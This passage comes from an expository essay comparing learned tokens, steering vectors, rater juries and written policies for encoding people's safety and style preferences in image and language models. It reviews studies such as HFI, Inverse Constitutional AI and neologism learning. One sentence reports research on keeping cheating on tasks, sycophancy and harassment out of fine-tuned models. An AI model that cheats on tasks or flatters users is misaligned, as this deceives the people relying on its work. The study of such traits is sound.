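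Moderators of online communities then designed juries of 12, of which 16 could be analysed. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters. The juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's verdicts, mostly on comments that had divided people. Some of these changes may come from the jury model's greater accuracy rather than from who sat on the jury.

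The software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose that members of one group would rate a comment 0.5 on average, members of another would rate it 1.8, and a comment counts as toxic above 1. A jury of eight from the first group and four from the second averages 0.93, so the comment passes. Replacing one of the eight with someone from the second group raises the average to 1.04 and reverses the verdict. The developer can then see that the verdict depends on the choice of jury.

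HFI could use a jury's predicted score in place of the reward model's score. The developer would also have to drop the top-50 rule, or the token would still represent only what the whole jury objects to. It would be better to have the jury reach a verdict on each picture, and for the developer to then sample equally from all the pictures it rejects.

### Fitting the model to each user

A jury still gives everyone the same verdict. Na and colleagues note that what counts as safe varies with individual sensitivity, culture and social norms, and that methods that retrain the model are hard to adapt to these differences. Once a developer has changed the weights, every user gets the same model. A token in the negative prompt, or a score that guides the image during generation, could in principle differ for each request.

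Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, combine the two approaches by training one model that takes a description of the user as a second input. Next to each cross-attention layer that reads the prompt, they add another that reads a user embedding, and they sum the outputs:

$$Z' = A_{\text{text}} + A_{\text{user}}.$$

Training changes only the added layers, using pairs of a harmful picture and a safe version of it. The safe picture counts as preferred if the user bans that kind of harm, and the harmful one does if the user allows it and the prompt includes a request for it. The same pair can therefore train the model toward opposite preferences for different users. Each user's embedding is 16 kilobytes, and generation takes about 6% longer.

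On SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, automatic classifiers flagged 58% of the original model's pictures for the team's own test prompts. With the added layers, they flagged 39% for the most permissive of five profiles and 10% for the strictest. GPT-4.1-mini rated 68% of outputs as within the user's limits, compared with 57% for the best method that put those limits into the prompt. For users not in the training data, the figures were 65% and 54%.

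However, Lei and colleagues invented these users by sampling 1,000 combinations of age, gender, religion and physical and mental health, and had a language model guess what each person would want to avoid. The limits are also named categories such as "violence", so the method personalises which categories apply to a user but not what those categories mean. An experiment with an older model suggests that the named categories account for most of the improvement. The original model respected the user's limits in 22% of outputs. This rose to 38% when the added layers had only the demographic profile, 51% with only the lists of banned and allowed categories, and 64% with both.

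Lei and colleagues acknowledge that inferring people's limits from their demographics can amount to stereotyping, and recommend that real systems let users set their own limits. A developer could go further and learn each user's embedding from their own ratings of pictures. Two people who both ban "nudity" could then differ about paintings, but each would first have to look at a fair number of unpleasant pictures.

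### One direction with a strength for each person

Most people won't rate hundreds of outputs, so it would help if a single number could describe how one person differs from another. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues tried something close to this in a language model in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (February 2026). They used real online conversations between students and 21 maths tutors, who differed in warmth, use of emojis and how much they explained. They first fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations from all the tutors, so that it wrote like an average one. They then paired each tutor's actual message with the one this model produced at the same point in the conversation, and treated the tutor's as preferred.

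From these pairs, they trained one steering vector $v$ for everyone, using a version of the BiPO objective, and a strength $\delta_i$ for each tutor. The software changes the activations $A_L$ at the last layer to

$$A_L + \alpha\,\delta_i\,v, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\frac{1}{I}\sum_{m=1}^{I} e^{u_m}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, $I$ is the number of tutors, and $u_i$ is the number that training adjusts for tutor $i$. The exponential makes every strength positive, and the division keeps their average at 1. Without the division, doubling $v$ and halving every $\delta_i$ would leave the result unchanged.

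In the middle of conversations, where most of the teaching happens, steering raised the similarity in meaning between the model's messages and the tutor's from 0.385 to 0.426. A language model compared steered and unsteered messages with the tutor's own and preferred the steered one 58.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the opening messages, which are mostly greetings, steering reduced the similarity from 0.392 to 0.321.

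The strengths that Lee and colleagues learned hardly differ from tutor to tutor. The standard deviation of $u_i$ is 0.106, so a tutor one standard deviation above the average gets a vector only about 11% stronger. So most of the improvement probably comes from the shared vector and would remain if every tutor had the same strength.

The design makes this likely. If the fine-tuned model writes like the average tutor, some tutors must be warmer than it and others cooler. Imitating a warm tutor would require $v$ and imitating a cool one would require $-v$, but a positive strength can't reverse the vector. One vector can only capture what the real tutors have in common that the fine-tuned model lacks, such as the habits of people typing quickly.

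Raters who object to the same things to different degrees can share one learned vector, with a different positive strength for each person. If one person can't bear any blood and another minds only gore, both could use one "blood" vector at different strengths, and someone who doesn't mind blood at all could have a strength near zero. But multiplying a harm score by a positive number never changes which of two pictures scores higher, so if one person finds a nude worse than a wound and another finds the wound worse, no choice of strengths can represent them both.

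Allowing negative strengths would help only when people are exact opposites. A more general repair is to use several vectors and give each person a strength for each:

$$A_L + \sum_k a_{ik}\,v_k.$$

Someone could then have a high steering strength for nudity and a low one for wounds. But each added vector requires more ratings from every person, and Subbiah and colleagues found that steering vectors tend to weaken one another when combined.

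### Should everyone get the same standard?

Lei and colleagues argue that a single standard will be too strict for some people and too lax for others. A medical teacher needs accurate anatomy that an ordinary filter might block, while a parent may want a much stricter filter than most adults would accept. If 60% of people object to painted nudes, removing them for everyone imposes the majority's taste on the other 40%, who could have looked at them without bothering anybody.

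The case for a common standard is that some pictures harm people other than the user who asked for them. Racist caricatures injure the people they target, so a user's tolerance of them is no reason to produce them. Lei and colleagues accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, must stay blocked whatever a user's settings. But they include hate, harassment and propaganda among the seven categories that each user may allow. This seems a mistake, because the people a hateful picture targets have no say in the user's settings.

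Personal settings make most sense when the viewer bears the harm. A shared standard makes most sense when other people bear it, but it protects a minority only if the rule for combining opinions gives the minority's objections enough weight. Suppose a picture demeans a group that makes up 10% of the raters, and only they object. They lose a majority vote, and the picture's average score of 0.1 gives it no chance of reaching HFI's top 50. Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury with the subject, for instance by reserving half the seats for women when a comment concerns harassment of women. This gives the people most affected more influence, but someone still has to decide which group a picture affects.

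### Who chooses the raters

In practice the developer chooses the raters, often by hiring whoever is available. Kim and colleagues describe theirs only as adults aged 19 or over. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study in which people from the communities concerned, drawing on their own experience, labelled posts about gangs differently from graduate students. People from these communities are rare on the platforms where researchers usually recruit, and a majority vote would override them even if they were recruited.

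Choosing raters deliberately has dangers. Gordon and colleagues point out that a developer who picks racist jurors, on purpose or by accident, will get a racist model. A company could also blame an unpopular decision on its jury. They recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries, let outsiders try other compositions, and allow the people affected to contest the selection, much as parties in American courts can contest the removal of a juror. Privacy is harder to protect. For example, reserving seats for gay jurors requires a record of which raters are gay, and such records can leak.

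## Could a better written description do the same work?

If a better written description worked as well as learning from ratings, developers would have less need to choose raters and settle their disagreements. Kim and colleagues compared the learned token only with a single word or a painter's name, so their experiments leave the question open. Studies of text filters and language models suggest that a written description can often match a learned vector if someone already knows what to ask for and the model follows instructions well. Descriptions do worse at fine distinctions and at recovering judgments that people gave without reasons.

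### Fifteen minutes of labelling or writing

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared the two approaches directly, though for filtering online comments rather than a model's outputs. They asked 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral. Each person marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", and these labels became the standard for that person's filters. Everyone then built a filter in three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each.

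For one filter, people labelled more comments to train a simple statistical classifier, and the software kept showing them the comments with the least certain predictions. For another, they wrote keyword rules, such as removing any comment that contained both the name of a political party and a word for violence. For the third, they described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with optional examples, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) applied the description.

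Recall is the share of unwanted comments that a filter removed. Precision is the share of removed comments that the person did want removed, and F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Accuracy is the share of all 100 comments that the filter sorted the same way the person did. The table shows the average differences between the finished filters. An asterisk marks differences too large to attribute to chance.

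| Filters compared | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt minus labels | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* | −0.003 |
| Prompt minus rules | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* | +0.001 |
| Rules minus labels | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 | −0.004 |

Prompting had the best F1, mainly because it caught more of the unwanted comments, but the three filters were practically equal in accuracy. For someone who wanted 35 of the 100 comments removed, which was the average, the prompt would catch about seven more unwanted comments than the labels would. Since accuracy hardly differed, it would also remove about seven more comments that the person wanted to keep. Wang and colleagues put more weight on F1, because a filter that removed nothing would already be right about 65% of the time. But 15 minutes of writing was no better than 15 minutes of labelling for overall agreement with a person's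 judgments.

The two systems in the comparison also differed in capability, as well as in the form of the instructions they received. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about insults, threats and American politics, while the classifier had to learn each person's preferences from scratch, in a session where people read an average of 133 comments. A language model that learned from the same labels might have matched the prompt's recall. But current models would probably follow the same prompts better than a 2023 version of GPT-4 did.

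People found labelling easiest when they had a feeling about what they disliked but no clear definition of it. They rated it less demanding and less frustrating than writing prompts or keyword rules. Prompts were easiest for people with a definite, general preference, such as removing hate speech, and keyword rules suited specific topics. Labelling required people to read far more unpleasant material than writing a prompt, for which they needed an average of only 53 comments. One participant worried that the classifier might learn the wrong pattern if the unwanted comments all mentioned Texas.

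Precision stopped improving for all three methods when people tried to refine their filters. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comments rather than narrow the ones they had. The prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average. Some people could not get GPT-4 to separate mild insults from serious ones, or threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot". One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let it through. Recall was still rising for the rules and labels when time ran out, so a longer session might have narrowed their gap with the prompts.

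### Teaching a language model a new word

A filter only sorts existing text. Researchers have compared words and vectors as ways of changing what a model writes by using neologism learning, a counterpart of textual inversion. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding. A typical prompt is a question followed by "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. Each prompt has a chosen answer that shows the target behaviour and a rejected answer that shows how the model normally responds.

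The training loss belongs to a family introduced in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). With the signs corrected, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c|x)}{p_\theta(y_r|x)} - \log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y_c|x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_r|x)}\right]\right) - \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c|x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_c|x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $p_\theta$ is the model with the new word's current embedding, and $p_{\theta_0}$ is the model with its starting embedding. The first term rewards any increase from the start in the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. Training could satisfy that term by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability fell further. The second term prevents this by rewarding any rise in the chosen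 answer's own probability.

Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign where the first term needs a minus. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, an earlier position paper (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), has the same plus sign, even though its text describes a comparison with the original ratio, which requires a minus. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) has the minus.

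Suppose that at the start of training the log-probability is −50 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one, so the log of their ratio is −10, and let $\beta$ be 0.2. With the minus sign, the two log-ratios cancel and the first term is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.69$. With the plus sign, they add up to −20 and the term is $-\log\sigma(-4) = 4.02$. Because the starting model is fixed, the wrong sign would change how much each pair counts but not the direction in which it moves the embedding. Training would push hard until the model favoured the chosen answer about as strongly as it had first favoured the rejected one. The plus sign is probably a misprint, not an error in the experiments.

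### How well the model could describe its new word

Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for seven behaviours in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. They then asked the model 12 questions about each word's meaning, such as what responses of that kind are like. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one written instruction. To test the instruction, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word, and they did the same with single-word synonyms that Gemma had suggested.

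The figures show how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers each version closed. For example, normal answers averaged 787 words and the training answers for "short" averaged 90, so answers of about 440 words would close half the gap. Figures above 100% mean the model went further than the training answers.

| Target behaviour | Learned word | Model's long description | First synonym |
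|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The learned word's advantage over the long description comes almost entirely from "like". Without it, the learned word averages 90% and the description 92%. A single synonym did much worse, which fits the idea that a concept's name alone works poorly compared with a learned token.

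Even the failure with "like" doesn't show that language can't express the behaviour. The researchers had produced the training answers with a plain instruction, "use the word 'like' as much as possible", but the model failed to recover it. The model instead described a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone", and gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for the new word. The new word's embedding had started as the embedding of "single", so the description seems to have picked up a trace of the starting word. HFI's nudity token could carry a similar trace of its starting word, "nude".

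Some descriptions worked for models but would mean nothing to a person reading them in a policy. Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms of the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers, and one suggestion was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

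### Did the new words carry anything that text could not?

All seven behaviours began as written instructions to a strong language model, and nobody rated answers to define them, so a sufficient description of each existed from the start. Park and colleagues compared a learned word with the original instruction for two behaviours in Mistral 7B, another small model. For short answers, the instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and the word closed 95.5%. For answers suited to young children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the word closed 69.2%. Two behaviours provide limited evidence, and the comparison favours text because the instruction had defined what counted as a good answer.

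A learned word can also help when an instruction is clear but the model can't follow it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim asked a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for answers of 600 to 1,000 words, and it never wrote enough. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained version of the word, many more answers had the right length. Similarly, some of HFI's gain over the word "nudity" could come from a stronger effect on the image model rather than a better definition of nudity.

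Better evidence for vectors comes from a concept that nobody had put into words. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. The learned word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. They did not try a written description, but it is hard to imagine what a useful one would say.

The position paper comes closest to learning a word from ratings of a model's own answers. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma write seven answers to each of 50 questions and score them from 1 to 5. They trained a new version of "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they used this new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored those answers 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. They report no result for the ordinary word "good", so it isn't clear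 that the training added anything. Replacing Gemma's scores with people's would be enough to turn the procedure into a version of HFI for text.

It is uncertain whether this would work for a harm. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) used learned words to keep unwanted traits out of a model during fine-tuning. This worked for cheating on tasks but not for sycophancy or harassment.

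### Turning ratings into written principles

A developer who already has ratings can try to turn them into text. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with pairs of chatbot answers and a label for the one that people preferred. They look for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce the labels:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{agreement}\bigl(p_o,\ p_M(c)\bigr), \qquad |c| \le n.$$

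Here $p_o$ stands for the original preferences, $p_M(c)$ for the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows the list $c$, and $n$ for the maximum number of principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and a model uses them to judge answers. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair and its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
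2. The software groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs and votes for the first answer, the second or neither.
5. The software drops principles that rarely apply or don't help, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

Nobody asks the raters to explain themselves, so it doesn't matter whether they know their own reasons. But the method can find only reasons that a language model can put into words.

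Findeis and colleagues extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them, presumably because it already shared most people's preferences. The researchers therefore reversed every label. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with them. In a larger test, with 324 pairs each for extraction and testing, the figures were 34% and 61%.

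The principles clearly overrode GPT-4o's preferences, but they did not recover the judgments very accurately. A one-line rule to choose the opposite of GPT-4o's preference would have scored 73% in the first test and 66% in the second.

Results on ordinary preferences are also modest. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three collections of preferences with six language models. On average, the principles led to the right choice for 64.5% of pairs not used to extract them, where guessing would give 50%. A refined version, ICAI+, which drops weak principles early and rewrites middling ones using cases where they succeeded and failed, reached 65.5%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because people disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. These were general preferences, so the results may not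 carry over to judgments of harm.

A network trained on the ratings might not do better than a written description when data are scarce. In small-data tests, Findeis and colleagues found that a fine-tuned reward model adapted to the preferences less well than a language model given extracted principles. They expect that a reward model trained on far more data might do better. HFI's reward model for nudity learned from only 650 responses, so extracted principles could be competitive at that scale, although nobody seems to have tried them on HFI's ratings.

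### Who applies the text?

A list of principles doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between them. Clifford and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying the same lists in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, or 78% with the refined principles. When a language model applies the list, some of its accuracy may come from its own preferences rather than from the list.

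Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they favoured the same answer only 72–73% of the time. But a single model asked twice chose the same answer only about 81% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore also appears within a single model, and changing models adds about eight percentage points. When Findeis and colleagues moved principles for the reversed labels between models, the principles worked somewhat less well in Claude models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with them.

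These problems also affect safety classifiers that read a written policy each time they judge something. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models of this kind. A developer can change the policy without retraining the classifier, so a policy is much easier to revise than a learned vector. The prompt-based filters that Wang and colleagues tested worked the same way, with each person writing a small policy.

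Classifiers that read a policy would probably work better for some harms than for others, as Kil and colleagues' rubric-reading judge did when judging pictures. The policy also has to mention the harm. ShieldGemma's policies omit stereotypes, and a developer could easily add a sentence about them, but the classifier would still have to recognise the stereotype in the picture.

### Which is easier to check and correct?

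A written description has a large advantage when people outside the company want to know what a model suppresses. They can read a rule that permits partly covered bodies at the beach, argue that it should also permit them in paintings, and propose a sentence to add. They can't do this with HFI's token, which is a list of 768 numbers. To change it, the developer would have to collect new ratings and learn the token again. This would take little effort, but it would be hard to predict what else the new token would suppress.

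Extracted principles can also reveal biases that raters might not admit. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 preferences, picked out those that suggested a bias, and tested them on about 13,000 more preferences. In two of the three collections, people preferred the answer that fit the description "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" in 57–58% of the pairs where the principle applied. In one collection, they preferred a numbered list in 73% of the relevant pairs. A reward model trained on these ratings would probably learn to favour padding and lists, and this bias would not be visible in its weights.

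Suppose raters objected more often to pictures of Black women in swimwear than to pictures of White women in the same clothes. A token learned from their ratings could reproduce the double standard without anyone noticing. An extraction method might state the double standard as a written principle, which the developer would delete at once. But it might instead produce a vague rule against "overly provocative" pictures. That rule sounds harmless, but it could hide the prejudice almost as well as the token, because the model applying it would have to judge which women are provocative.

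An extracted principle also may not be the raters' real reason. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with people's choices, and that several lists may fit the same data equally well. They warn that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice about a group.

A vector can also be partly inspected. A developer can have an image model draw what a token stands for, or look through the 50 pictures behind it. With a language model, an auditor can use Hewitt and colleagues' test, replacing the learned word with its description and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. For "like", the 32% result would have been a clear sign that the description had missed something important. A good result is less conclusive, since the word and the description could still differ on prompts the auditor did not try.

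The argument that vectors can express what language can't is weaker than it looks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a description might exist for any concept, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. They defend new words mainly because a short word is easier to use and to combine with others. For a harm, a long description is worth the inconvenience if people can contest it. The case for a vector is stronger when people agree in their reactions but neither they nor a capable language model can write a rule that predicts those reactions. None of these studies found such a harm.

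### Combining ratings with text

Participants in Wang and colleagues' study started adding examples to their written prompts on their own. When they couldn't explain a distinction, many pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged, and four people used more than five examples. Adding examples works better with stronger models. Hewitt and colleagues tested five behaviours by putting ten examples of each into a prompt, with a chosen and a rejected answer for every example. The examples closed an average of 46% of the gap in the small Gemma model but 96% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer with a capable model could therefore keep a readable policy and attach rated examples for the cases that the policy describes badly.

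Ratings can also help improve the policy. A developer could write a first draft, have a language model apply it to outputs that people have rated, and look at the disagreements. Some would come from mistakes by the model or careless ratings, but others would show where the policy needs an exception. Wang and colleagues propose something similar, in which a language model revises a prompt to fit a few difficult examples that the user has labelled. Each new draft would need testing on fresh ratings, because a policy with enough exceptions can fit any set of examples.

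A learned word can also appear in an ordinary sentence, where the surrounding text can limit or extend its meaning. Park and colleagues found that asking for a "not ~kidmode" answer made Mistral's explanations more technical. Combining learned words is less reliable: when they used their two together, the model closed 84.5% of the gap for short answers but only 23.4% for answers suited to children. Hewitt and colleagues raised the average for pairs of words from 52% to 76% by training each word in several differently phrased requests. This would probably be harder with image models, which handle words like "without" badly.

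For HFI, the most useful combination would also test whether it needs people's ratings at all. As with steering vectors, a developer could learn one token from people's ratings and another from the labels of a model given the raters' guideline, then remove each token from a separate copy of the image model. New raters would judge the two copies' images. If they preferred those from the copy that used people's ratings, that would be evidence that the guideline had left something out.
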